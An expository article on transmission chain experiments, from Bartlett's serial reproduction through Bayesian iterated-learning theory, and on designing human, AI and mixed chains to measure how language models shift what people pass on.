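# Transmission chain experiments as a method for measuring AI influence on cultural evolution

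## What a transmission chain experiment is

A transmission chain experiment is a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story, studies a picture or learns a skill and then reproduces it. The next person receives only that reproduction and reproduces it for the person after them. Researchers keep every version and compare them. They have used the method since the 1930s to find out which kinds of information survive retelling and how the rest changes. Since 2023, some researchers have included AI systems in the chain, either alongside people or in place of them.

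The seed is the material that the first participant receives. Each participant is a link in the chain, and each round of passing on is a generation, so in a simple chain the fourth link is also the fourth generation. Researchers usually run several chains side by side, because one careless participant can skew the results of a single chain.

### Bartlett's retellings

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method, which he called serial reproduction, and published the results in his 1932 book *Remembering*. The chapter that introduces it, reprinted as *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), explains his motive. Bartlett had already found that individuals who repeatedly recalled the same passage changed it to better fit the conventions and beliefs of their own group. In daily life, a rumour or story passes through many such people before it settles into a fixed form, and Bartlett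 wanted to see the combined effect of their changes.

Bartlett's participants read folk tales, descriptions of sporting events and other short texts, and reproduced them from memory for the next person. The best known of these texts is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that he gave to students in Cambridge. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the texts became much shorter along the chains and lost their details until little more than the gist remained. They also became more coherent and more familiar, as participants dropped supernatural events that made no sense to English readers or replaced them with ordinary ones. Participants still reproduced folk tales more accurately than any other material, which Bartlett attributed to people already knowing how a story of that type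 goes. He concluded that people usually remember by rebuilding material from its gist and what they already know, rather than by copying it.

Bartlett's observations were informal. *Bartlett revisited*, a modern comparison, tested them more strictly using lists of words. The number of correct words held steady when one person recalled a list several times, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. In both conditions, people also recalled, at a steady rate, words that had never been on the list but that people tend to associate with it. These false words therefore made up a growing share of the recalled words along the chain, even though people were not inventing more of them.

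### Culture as something that evolves

Bartlett used the method mainly to study memory, but many of the researchers who revived it around 2000 were studying the broader subject of cultural evolution. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines culture as any information that people learn from one another, including beliefs, skills, norms and languages. Cultural evolution is change in that information through variation (people hold different versions), transmission (they learn versions from others) and selection (some versions spread better than others).

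Cultural change can take a direction from selection or from biased transformation, in which people alter what they receive and tend to alter it in the same way. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) contrasts the two processes. A folk tale may lose its ghosts because listeners prefer to repeat the versions without them, or because each teller leaves them out. The overall trend looks the same in both cases. A chain with one person at each position can help to separate the two processes, since nobody in it chooses whom to copy.

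### The linear chain

Bartlett's design, in which each person passes material to the next, is still the simplest. Mesoudi, Whiten and the psychologist Robin Dunbar used it in 2006 to look for a content bias, a tendency to keep or pass on some kinds of content more than others. They hypothesized from evolutionary theory that if primate intelligence evolved mainly to handle social life, people should be especially good at passing on news about other people's dealings.

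In the second of their two experiments, the researchers ran ten chains of four people. The seed texts were a piece of gossip about an intense relationship, an account of everyday social dealings, a text about one individual's behaviour and a text about the physical environment. They matched the texts for narrative coherence so that differences in coherence could not explain the result. They then broke each seed into propositions, its smallest separate statements, and counted how many survived at each link. Both social texts retained more propositions than the two non-social ones. The account of everyday dealings did about as well as the gossip, so the advantage of social texts does not seem to depend on scandal.

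Mesoudi and Whiten cite other human chain experiments in which descriptions that broke a few intuitive expectations, such as a ghost walking through walls, survived better than ordinary or merely bizarre ones. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, add a bias toward negative information, and note that language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same stories. They agree with the common criticism that linear chains are unrealistic, since people outside the laboratory learn repeatedly and from several others. But they defend the design because isolating one influence requires leaving out most of the others.

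### Iterated learning

Iterated learning also uses a chain of participants, but each one has to infer the rule, language or category behind a set of examples rather than just retell what they received. They then produce new examples for the next participant to learn from.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, asked people to learn an "alien" language of 27 labels for pictures of coloured shapes in motion. The labels given to the first participant in each chain were random strings of syllables. Each participant trained on about half of the pictures and then named all 27. The next participant trained on a fresh selection of about half of those answers. Participants believed they were copying the alien's language as well as they could. None guessed that their answers would go to somebody else, and many did not notice that the test included pictures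 they had never seen.

The researchers measured transmission error as the number of letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one participant's label into the previous participant's, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Across four chains of ten people, the error fell by an average of 0.75. Late in some chains, participants reproduced every label perfectly, even for pictures they had not been shown. They could do this because the languages had shrunk from 27 distinct words to between two and five by the end of the chains. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved sideways and *poi* anything that spiralled, so a learner who had seen half of the language could work out the rest.

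That language is very easy to learn but nearly useless. A second experiment, again with four chains of ten, differed in one way. Whenever a participant had used the same word for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those word-picture pairs in the next person's training material. Error still fell, by 0.43, but the final languages kept between 12 and 23 words. In some of them, the words had developed parts that nobody had designed, such as a beginning that stood for colour, a middle for shape and an ending for motion.

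Each experiment had only four chains, though the error fell in every one. The contrast between the experiments matters more for anyone who wants to use a chain to infer what its participants are like, because the same kind of learner produced two quite different sorts of language depending on what the experimenters passed on to the next learner. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, review mathematical results in which such chains come to reflect what learners expected before they saw any data, but those results hold only under particular assumptions about how people learn.

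### Groups with changing members

Communities rarely pass anything down through a chain of single individuals. In the replacement design, a small group works on a task, and the experimenters replace one member at a time with a newcomer until nobody from the original group is left. Each replacement counts as a generation.

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, used transmission chains to test whether skill can build up as it passes from person to person. Some participants made paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible, and others built towers of spaghetti and modelling clay to stand as high as possible. Each task had ten chains of ten people. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched for five minutes and then built for five, so for most of the session two people were building while two watched. The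 first planes flew 226.5 centimetres on average and the tenth 714.6. The towers grew from 33.5 to 53.3 centimetres. The tower result is less certain because the difference between the first and tenth positions barely reached statistical significance on a lenient test, although the trend over all ten positions was clear. Designs from the same chain also resembled one another more than designs from different chains, roughly as one would expect of local traditions.

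The experiment lacked a comparison with people who built alone for as long as the groups did. Mesoudi and Whiten point out that without one it is hard to tell whether the groups achieved anything that a single persistent builder could not.

Experimenters can also use replacement groups to measure how long an outside influence lasts. In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. They planted confederates who greatly exaggerated the distance, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the group's members one by one. Traces of the exaggerated estimate remained for four or five generations after the last confederate had left, and then the groups drifted back to the estimates people give without confederates. The setting also appears to affect how long the influence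 lasts. When the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 with instructions that presented the group as an organisation, newcomers adopted the arbitrary estimate more faithfully.

### Why several links and not one

A single retelling mixes a person's systematic biases with random error, and the two have different effects over a chain. Derex and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants resized the image of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's version. People cannot see size differences below about 3 per cent, so each copy was slightly off. Because these errors have no preferred direction, they should make the axes grow in some chains and shrink in others while the average size stays the same. The sizes did spread apart at about the predicted rate.

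Now suppose that each person also makes the axe 1 per cent too large without noticing. This bias is hard to see in a single copy, where the typical random error is 3 per cent. But the bias compounds, making the axe about 10 per cent too large after ten links and about 64 per cent too large after fifty. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the number of links, to around 9 per cent after ten and 21 per cent after fifty. Over a long chain, the bias therefore becomes larger than the random error.

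This arithmetic slightly overstates the advantage of a chain. If researchers could measure a shift as small as 1 per cent, ten people who each copied the original once would reveal the average shift about as reliably, because their errors would cancel out too. But their copies would not show whether the shift keeps accumulating, fades out or reverses with further copying. The psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima ran chains using a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others went against them. According to *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of methods, people in the first two generations reproduced the details that went against the stereotypes. Later in the chains the story moved toward the stereotypes, so an experiment with only one link would have been misleading.

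### When a link is an AI

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting repeatedly, which lets it summarise, continue or retell text a user gives it.

Such a program can easily serve as a link in a chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction such as "rephrase", then passed the output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. They repeated this for 50 generations, several times the length of the human chains above. Their reasoning was roughly Bartlett's, that a bias negligible in one output may add up over many.

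A chain of AI models only partly resembles a human chain. People differ in their tendencies, some of which cancel out along the chain, whereas copies of one model repeat the same tendencies at every step. Participants in Bartlett's experiments wrote from memory, while a model has the whole text available as it writes, so its omissions are not due to forgetting. People and models may therefore lose the same details from a story for different reasons. Outside the laboratory, a storyteller with odd tendencies affects a few listeners, but one widely used model can rewrite texts for a great many people, and increasingly works from text that other models wrote.

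Mesoudi counts the influence of AI on human cultural evolution among the field's open questions. People worry most about slow drift, meaning gradual change over years in what a population believes or values. Unlike drift in population genetics, which is random, this change may well have a direction. If AI systems biased each retelling very slightly, no single reader would notice, and transmission chains are the standard method for detecting such small biases. But a chain takes only an hour or an afternoon, and participants usually pass along a story or a set of labels in which they have no stake. They can also retell something without believing it. This leaves open how much researchers can learn from such chains about slow drift in human beliefs and values, and which parts of the problem need other evidence.

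## What the end of a chain measures

The seed enters a chain once, while participants' habits affect the material at every link. In a long enough chain, the seed should therefore stop mattering, and the final versions should depend only on who passed the material on and how. Psychologists have used this idea to infer people's expectations from the last generations of a chain, and researchers also rely on it when they use chains to find the biases of AI systems. Whether the inference works depends on how each participant learns and on whether the participants are alike.

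### One learner

The best-known version of the argument concerns iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume learners who follow Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Each learner considers several hypotheses, such as possible languages. The prior, P(h), is the probability that the learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data. Psychologists also call it an inductive bias. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of seeing the data d if h is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability that the learner gives to h after seeing the data:

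P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the rule with two languages that each contain a single word, "gavagai". Speakers say it when they see some objects and stay silent for others. Suppose the two languages agree about half of the objects people come across, and speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time. A learner gives language 1 a prior of 60 per cent and then sees one speaker respond to one object. If the languages agree about that object, the probability of language 1 stays at 60 per cent whatever the speaker does. If they disagree, a response that fits language 1 raises the probability to 97 per cent, and one that fits language 2 lowers it to 7 per cent.

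Griffiths and Kalish use the term "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including earlier experience and the limits of memory. It need not be a conscious belief or innate. On that reading, a language model's prior would include whatever its training has made it likely to write.

### From one learner to a chain

A learner with a posterior still has to settle on one hypothesis. Researchers call the learner a sampler if it picks at random in proportion to the posterior. If a hypothesis has a probability of 97 per cent, a sampler picks it 97 times in 100. The sampler then uses the hypothesis it picked to produce data for the next link.

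This makes it possible to calculate how likely a learner is to adopt hypothesis i when the previous learner held hypothesis j. For every possible set of data, multiply the probability that the previous learner produces it by the probability that the new learner responds to it by choosing i. Then add up the results:

Q(i | j) = Σ P(i | d) × P(d | j), summed over all possible data d

In the gavagai example, a learner whose teacher speaks language 1 ends up with language 2 about 24 per cent of the time. When the teacher speaks language 2, the learner ends up with language 1 about 36 per cent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the previous learner's language. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a Markov chain.

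The stationary distribution of a Markov chain is the distribution that one more link leaves unchanged. For samplers, it equals the prior. To see why, suppose that across a large number of parallel chains, the share of learners holding each hypothesis already matches the prior at some generation.

1. The data that these learners produce then have the probability Σ P(d | j) × P(j), summed over all hypotheses j. That is the definition of P(d).
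2. The next learner adopts hypothesis i with probability Σ P(i | d) × P(d), summed over all data.
3. By Bayes' rule, P(i | d) × P(d) equals P(d | i) × P(i).
4. The probabilities of all possible data under hypothesis i add up to 1, so the sum in step 2 comes to P(i), the prior again.

In the gavagai example, when 60 per cent of chains are in language 1, about 14 per cent of all chains switch from language 1 to language 2 at the next link and about 14 per cent switch the other way.

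The proof also requires that chains can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of links, and that they don't cycle through the hypotheses in a fixed order. The shares then approach the prior, whatever the seed.

The result describes each language's share across many chains, or in one chain over a very long time. A single gavagai chain switches between the languages indefinitely and spends about 60 per cent of its time in language 1, so its last link provides very little evidence about the prior.

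The result also doesn't guarantee that a laboratory chain is long enough to reach its end point. For samplers, the amount of data passed between links doesn't affect where the chain ends up, but it strongly affects how quickly it gets there. Learners who see more data adopt the previous language more faithfully, so the seed matters for longer. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, simulated chains in which each learner saw ten examples. Some languages stayed dominant for hundreds of generations, while human chains usually last around ten generations.

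### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

The end of a chain no longer matches the prior if learners choose slightly differently. Suppose they always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the gavagai example, they then switch to language 2 only when they see evidence for it, and choose language 1 whenever the evidence is neutral. In the long run, 95 per cent of them speak language 1, although its prior is 60 per cent. The share would still be 95 per cent if the prior were 51 or 90 per cent. The end of this chain therefore shows which language the learners favour, but almost nothing about how strongly.

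Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found the same effect in a larger model in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, and published a journal article under that title in 2007. Each language in the model had four meanings, each expressed in one of four ways, giving 256 possible languages. Four of these were fully regular, with all the meanings following the same pattern. The simulated learners slightly preferred regularity, and the four regular languages had a combined prior of about 2 per cent. When maximisers learned from ten examples each, the long-run share of these languages was 58 per cent. With only three examples each, it rose to 84 per cent, because learners with less evidence rely more on their prior. In a chain of samplers, the share would have stayed at about 2 per cent.

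A very weak bias in each participant can produce a strong pattern at the end of a chain, so researchers cannot infer the size of the bias from that pattern unless they know how the participants choose.

The evidence on how people choose is mixed. *Model 16*, a tutorial by Mesoudi on simulating iterated learning, reports that the psychologists Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths found in 2009 that their participants behaved more like samplers. Reali and Griffiths also estimated how strongly people expect a language to use one form consistently, on a scale where 1 means no expectation and values near 0 mean a very strong one. Their estimate was 0.052, while a similar experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues gave 0.605. Both estimates suggest that people expect regularity, but they differ more than tenfold, so a prior estimated in one task may not apply to another.

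### A test on people

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned how tall a vertical bar should be for each width. After 50 training trials with feedback, the student set the height for 50 widths without feedback, half of them new. Those answers became the training material for the next student. The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing of widths and heights.

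Earlier experiments had shown that people learn rising straight lines most easily, so the researchers knew which bias to expect. In 28 of the 32 chains, the students' answers came to follow a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

The experiment shows clearly that people's expectations can overwrite a seed within a few links, even when the seed is their exact opposite. It is weaker evidence that the final shares equal the prior. The researchers had no separate measure of how much weight people give to rising and falling lines, and a chain of maximisers would also have ended mostly with rising ones. They acknowledged needing far more data to show that the chains had reached their stationary distribution. The seed may also have mattered a little, since two of the three chains that ended with a falling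 line had started with one.

### Attraction without Bayesian learners

Cultural attraction theory offers a similar account without assuming that anyone follows Bayes' rule. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, who developed it in the 1990s, argued, much as Bartlett had, that people reconstruct ideas rather than copy them, and that their reconstructions depart from the original more often in some directions than in others. An attractor is a form that these changes lead toward from many different starting points. The term only describes the pattern, so researchers still have to find its causes. These may be psychological, as when a familiar kind of story is easier to remember, or environmental, such as the tools and materials people have.

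In *Model 16*, Mesoudi notes that the Bayesian result is consistent with this theory, since both explain stable cultural patterns by the biases of individuals. The theory makes a weaker claim than the Bayesian result because it does not predict that the end of a chain will equal anything in a participant's mind. To apply the theory to a chain, researchers only need to count how often a link turns one form into another.

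The attractor framework is the safer one for AI links because it doesn't require deciding whether a language model is a sampler, a maximiser or neither. Researchers have already estimated attractors from the outputs of language model chains. They describe an attractor by its position (the form the chain moves toward) and its strength (how much of the remaining distance a typical link covers).

### Chains whose links differ

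Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that all learners have the same prior. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) showed that a chain of people with different priors usually does not end at the average of those priors.

In their first simulation, learners heard ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and then produced ten of their own. Half of the learners had a weak bias in favour of the rule and expected 67 per cent of sentences to follow it. The other half had a strong bias against the rule and expected 9 per cent. When each type learned only from its own kind, the chains ended at 67 and 9 per cent, as the proof predicts. When the two types were mixed, the chain ended at 27 per cent, below the average of 38 per cent.

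The reason is that the two types give different weight to what they hear. In this model a prior acts like sentences the learner has already heard, three for the weak bias and 11 for the strong one. After ten real sentences, the weakly biased learner's own expectation makes up 3/13 of the final estimate, or 23 per cent, while the strongly biased learner's makes up 11/21, or 52 per cent. Averaging the two expectations, 67 and 9 per cent, with those weights gives 27 per cent. The weakly biased learners also moved much further from their own expectation, dropping from 67 to 36 per cent of sentences following the rule, while the strongly biased learners rose only from 9 to 17.5 per cent.

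A small minority can therefore have a large effect if the majority has no firm view. In another simulation, 95 per cent of the learners had no preference and 5 per cent were almost certain that sentences should follow the rule. By the end of the chain, nearly 80 per cent of sentences followed it, although the learners' initial expectations averaged about 52 per cent. When Navarro and colleagues replaced the samplers with maximisers, almost every sentence followed the rule after 100 generations.

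Learners can also differ in how much they trust one another. In a hypothetical jury, jurors vote secretly on a notepad they pass round, and each can read the imprint of the previous vote. The "goats" ignore the imprint and vote for the plaintiff 40 per cent of the time. The "sheep" lean 60 per cent toward the plaintiff and treat the previous vote as new evidence. A jury of sheep ends up voting for the plaintiff about 67 per cent of the time, more than any of them would alone, because they count the same trial evidence twice. In a jury with equal numbers of sheep and goats, the figure is 43 to 45 per cent, depending on whether the sheep take the previous vote to be right 95 or 90 per cent of the time. Both figures are well below the 50 per cent average of the jurors' leanings.

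The researchers then looked for the same pattern in people. They asked Americans and Australians who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election and offered four names, including those of two retired politicians who were not standing. A knowledgeable but slightly drunk friend recommended one of the names, chosen at random. Among the 320 people who received this advice, 60 per cent of the Americans followed it, while most of the Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull, the sitting prime minister, whatever the friend had said. Another 80 people gave their own probabilities without advice.

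The researchers simulated the chains afterwards by repeatedly drawing a recorded answer and treating it as the advice for the next person, so no participant saw another's answer. This is legitimate as long as people respond only to the advice itself, but it leaves out anything that might happen between real people. With only Americans in the chain, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister. Turnbull became the most common answer once 10 to 20 per cent of the chain was Australian. When 90 per cent was Australian, even the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time.

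The minority's influence was helpful here, since the Australians knew more. The experiment also casts doubt on whether a chain of similar people ends at the view they would hold without advice. Americans who received no advice gave Brown a 23 per cent probability, but the all-American chain ended at 42 per cent. Chance may explain part of the gap, because only about 50 Americans received each piece of advice. Many of them may also have been maximisers, or they may have differed among themselves.

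In further simulations, Navarro and colleagues gave every learner a slightly different prior. The average moved only when the most extreme learners were also the most confident and more of them were on one side than the other. Otherwise their effects cancelled out, though the learners' answers still became more alike.

### An example with an AI link

The following example applies this to a mixed chain, one that contains both people and AI, using invented numbers. Suppose a text can be in one of two states, A or B. It might present a claim as uncertain in state A and as fact in state B.

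When a person retells the text, A turns into B with probability 0.10, and B turns into A with the same probability. When an AI retells it, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05. An AI fills each position in the chain with probability 0.2. The average probability that A turns into B at a link is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and the average probability that B turns into A is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

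Griffiths and Kalish show that in a chain with two states, the long-run share of B is the probability of moving into B divided by the sum of the probabilities of moving into and out of B. Here that is 0.14 / 0.23, or 61 per cent. With people only it is 50 per cent, and with AI only it is 86 per cent. An average of those two shares, weighted 80 per cent to people and 20 per cent to AI, would be 57 per cent. The actual share is higher because the AI changes the text more often than people do, which gives it 30 per cent of the influence on the long-run share with only 20 per cent of the links.

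The same formula gives the speed at which chains approach the long-run share. Each link closes 23 per cent of the remaining gap, or 20 per cent in a chain of people only. If every chain starts in state A, the share of chains in state B grows as follows.

| Generation | People only | 20% AI links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 34% | 44% |
| 10 | 45% | 56% |
| 20 | 49% | 61% |
| Long run | 50% | 61% |

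After one link, the two kinds of chain differ by 4 percentage points, which a small experiment would easily miss. After five links, they differ by more than 10 points, and further links add little to the difference.

If the AI then leaves, people close 20 per cent of the remaining gap with each retelling, so the gap halves about every three generations. An 11-point gap falls below 3 points after six generations. How long the AI's influence lasts depends entirely on the people who remain. If they were much more faithful and changed the text in either direction with a probability of only 0.01, the share of B would reach 79 per cent while the AI was present, and the gap would take about 34 generations to halve after it left. People who retell the text more accurately give the AI more influence because they also preserve its changes.

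The example also shows why researchers cannot use a chain made only of AI links to predict what the same AI will do among people. Another AI might ignore the text it receives and write version B six times out of seven. On its own it would produce B 86 per cent of the time, like the AI above. But if it held 20 per cent of the positions in a chain with people, the long-run share of B would be 70 per cent instead of 61. The two attractors have the same position but different strengths, and a researcher who looked only at the ends of the all-AI chains could not tell them apart.

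### When the example fails

The calculation assumes that each link sees only the latest version and that the probabilities never change. People must therefore not become more like the AI by reading its texts, and the AI must not be retrained during the experiment. The AI's positions must also be random. If it took every fifth position, for example, the share of B would jump after each AI link and fall back in between. The linear chain matters less, because Griffiths and Kalish show that the same long-run shares apply to a very large population in which each learner learns from one randomly chosen person.

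A linear chain leaves out selection, which changes the result. If texts in state A get 20 per cent more retellers than texts in state B, the long-run share of B falls from 61 to 46 per cent in the mixed population and from 50 to 34 per cent with people only. The AI still makes a difference of about 12 points, but most texts now end up in state A, which the AI tends to remove. Mesoudi gives a historical example in *Model 16*. The theory that bad air causes disease is more intuitive than germ theory, but germ theory replaced it by being more accurate. A chain without selection would probably have favoured the bad-air theory. Selection can also favour the AI's version and preserve it after the AI is gone.

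The calculation also fails when a population has several stable states. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) changed one assumption in Griffiths and Kalish's model by letting each learner hear examples from several people instead of one. The learners were samplers with a prior of 60 per cent for one of two languages. Each heard three examples, and speakers made mistakes 5 per cent of the time. With one teacher per learner, the share of people speaking the favoured language settled at 60 per cent. With several, it rose to 98 per cent if at least about 45 per cent of people spoke that language at the start, and otherwise the other language took over almost completely.

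This happens because the learners assume that all their examples come from a single language. If two examples fit one language and one fits the other, the evidence favours the majority by 19 to 1 rather than 2 to 1, so common languages become more common. Smith notes that learners who realised their teachers might speak different languages could behave differently. But if people do assume a single language, the effect of an AI no longer fades at a steady rate after it leaves. A brief push disappears unless it crosses the threshold, in which case it could change the population permanently. A linear chain cannot reveal such a threshold, because each learner has only one teacher.

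Finally, people can often check what they hear against the world. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, proved that if learners also draw conclusions from the things they talk about, a chain ends near a mixture of their prior and what those things suggest. They tested this by having people learn and pass on names for 36 squares that varied in size and shade. Some chains had a clear gap between small and large squares, and others had one between dark and light squares. The names came to follow whichever gap was there. The experiment had only two chains of 20 people per condition, but both pairs of chains showed the pattern. An AI's effect on claims people can check for themselves, such as whether a local shop is open, may therefore be much smaller than a chain of retellings suggests, but people can't check many moral and political beliefs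 this way.

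## Choosing the comparison, the task and the AI's place in the chain

An experiment on AI influence has to estimate a difference: what a human population would pass on with the AI present, minus what the same population would pass on without it. Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. For a transmission chain, it is:

effect at generation g = average outcome at generation g with AI − average outcome at generation g without AI

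The outcome can be anything researchers can score in a text, such as the share of a news story's caveats that survive. Researchers randomly assign seeds and participants to separate sets of chains, known as arms, and compare the arms' average scores, because no single chain can run both with and without the AI.

### What each arm adds

Researchers need a human-only arm because people also change what they pass on. If most of a story's caveats disappear from chains that include an AI, they might also have disappeared from chains of people. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), every chain consists of language models with the same fixed instruction, and people judge the text only at the end. This design can show how the models' changes affect readers, but not whether a chain of people would have changed the text just as much.

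An AI-only arm is cheap to run and shows how the AI changes a text without people in the chain. It cannot replace a mixed arm, because two AIs whose AI-only chains end with similar texts can still have different effects among people. But it can help explain the mixed arm's results, because if mixed chains differ from human-only chains in the same direction as AI-only chains do, the AI's own tendencies are a likely cause. For *Who Remembers What?* (2025), Acharjee, Aich and colleagues built a dataset of 700 five-step chains, with all three arms and a fourth in which different models took turns.

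Researchers also have to decide what "without the AI" means. An AI summary may replace one that a person would have written, or it may come between readers and an original they would otherwise have seen. In the invented two-state text from the previous section, if the AI is at the third and seventh of ten links and all chains start in state A, 55 per cent end in state B. Without the AI, 45 per cent of ten-person chains and 42 per cent of eight-person chains would end in state B. The AI's effect is therefore 10 percentage points if it replaces two people and 13 points if it adds two steps.

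For tasks that build a skill, some researchers prefer a different baseline, one person who works for as long as the whole chain. Derex and colleagues tried this with a computer game about inventing tools. People who returned for four 25-minute sessions scored higher than chains of four people who had 25 minutes each, partly because they had more practice. In the last session, returning players needed about 3 minutes to rebuild earlier inventions, while newcomers in the chains needed nearly 9. A lone worker therefore differs from a chain in experience as well as in the number of people contributing. To measure AI influence, the human-only chain is the better baseline because the AI takes over only some of the links.

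### The AI's role

An AI can take part in a chain in at least five ways.

| Role | What the AI does | What the next person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes a new text from a prompt or someone's idea | The AI's text |
| Summariser | Shortens a text | The AI's version of that text |
| Editor | Revises a person's draft | The person's content, partly reworded |
| Adviser | Comments or makes suggestions | A person's text, with any advice that person accepted |
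| Demonstrator | Performs a task while others watch | A series of moves to copy |

Using the AI as a summariser is closest to the traditional retelling task. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used ChatGPT this way in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, with stories from five earlier human studies. Using the AI as an adviser is closer to how people consult a chatbot while writing, but the measured effect then depends on how often they take the advice.

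In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined several roles by dividing the writing of a story into six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) used the AI as a demonstrator that had learned to collect points in a puzzle where the best strategy begins with losses, which most people avoid. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI can also rank or recommend what others have made, which affects which versions spread without changing their content.

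### Share and position

Using AI for a large share of the links in a chain makes its effect easier to detect, but the mix of humans and AI may not match any real population. Researchers cannot simply scale the result down to a smaller share, because an AI's influence may not be proportional to its share of the links. To draw conclusions about other shares, they should test at least two.

The position of the AI links affects the result even when their share of the chain stays the same. In the two-state example, two AI links at the start of a ten-link chain leave 50 per cent of texts in state B, because the eight people who follow undo most of the change. Two AI links at the end leave 67 per cent. Li and colleagues found that the effect of giving a human one role in an otherwise all-AI chain also depended on the stage. Placing the AI at random positions averages the result over many arrangements.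 If researchers fix the position instead, they can line up all the chains and see what happens just after the AI's turn.

### What people know, and whom they can copy

People may treat a text differently if they think an AI wrote it. Youngblood and colleagues describe research in which musicians who believed they were improvising with an AI expected less of it musically and felt freer to take risks, even when a hidden person was playing. An experiment that labels only the AI's texts therefore measures the combined effect of the label and the text.

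Li and colleagues told participants that the material might come from a person or an AI, and Brinkmann and colleagues gave a similar warning. The same warning in every arm cannot explain a difference between the arms, but it means that participants in the human-only arm also suspect that an AI is involved. To measure the effect of the label itself, researchers would have to vary the stated author separately from the real one, which takes about twice as many chains and requires misleading some participants.

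Brinkmann and colleagues also let people choose whom to learn from. Each learner saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to watch. Machines held three of the eight places in the first generation, but 90 per cent of the next generation's learners chose a machine. In their simulation, the machines' effect disappeared when learners copied somebody at random. An experiment without choice could therefore miss an influence that depends on people seeing that the AI does well. But when people choose, researchers can't control how much of the AI's output they receive.

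### A line or a network

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, arranged participants in a five-by-five grid. Each participant chose a story from a neighbouring place and elaborated on it, and new participants took over in each of 25 rounds. They compared a human-only network, an AI-only network and one that was half human and half AI. A grid is more realistic than a line because participants choose which of several stories to retell.

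A network also needs many participants. The human-only condition used 625 people, enough for exactly one grid over 25 rounds. Stories in the same grid influence one another, so 625 stories from one grid are much weaker evidence than 625 independent ones. The result may also depend on the shape of the network. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on human groups in which dense connections helped with easy problems, while sparser ones helped with hard problems by preserving different solutions. A linear chain is the better starting point for measuring how an AI changes a text, and a network is better for studying which texts people choose to spread.

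### Seeds, instructions and number of links

Seeds from earlier human experiments let researchers compare their results with published ones. But these seeds may also be in a language model's training data, along with discussions of how people distort them. New seeds avoid this problem. An experiment also needs several seeds. Shiiku and colleagues started every network with the same story about a man whose cat had his key, so their results may partly reflect that story. Li and colleagues used four writing prompts, each for the same number of chains in every arm.

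The instruction defines the task, so Perez and colleagues set three different tasks when they told models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that restrictive instructions can reduce distortion. Researchers should therefore choose an instruction that fits the role they want to study, and give people and AI the same one.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield stopped after three steps because, in their pilot tests, ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first step. People keep changing a text for longer. *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024) used ten steps for both people and GPT-4, on the grounds that human chains settle faster than theory predicts. It compensated for the short chains by running many of them. When the number of participants is fixed, making chains longer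 reduces how many can be run.

### People remember, models reread

In most chains, people write from memory while a model has the text in view, so the human and AI arms differ in their task as well as in their participants' biases. The gap in memory is large. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) found that people and a model were about equally accurate at predicting the words of a passage the first time they encountered it. When the passage was repeated, people improved gradually, while the model jumped to near-perfect recall.

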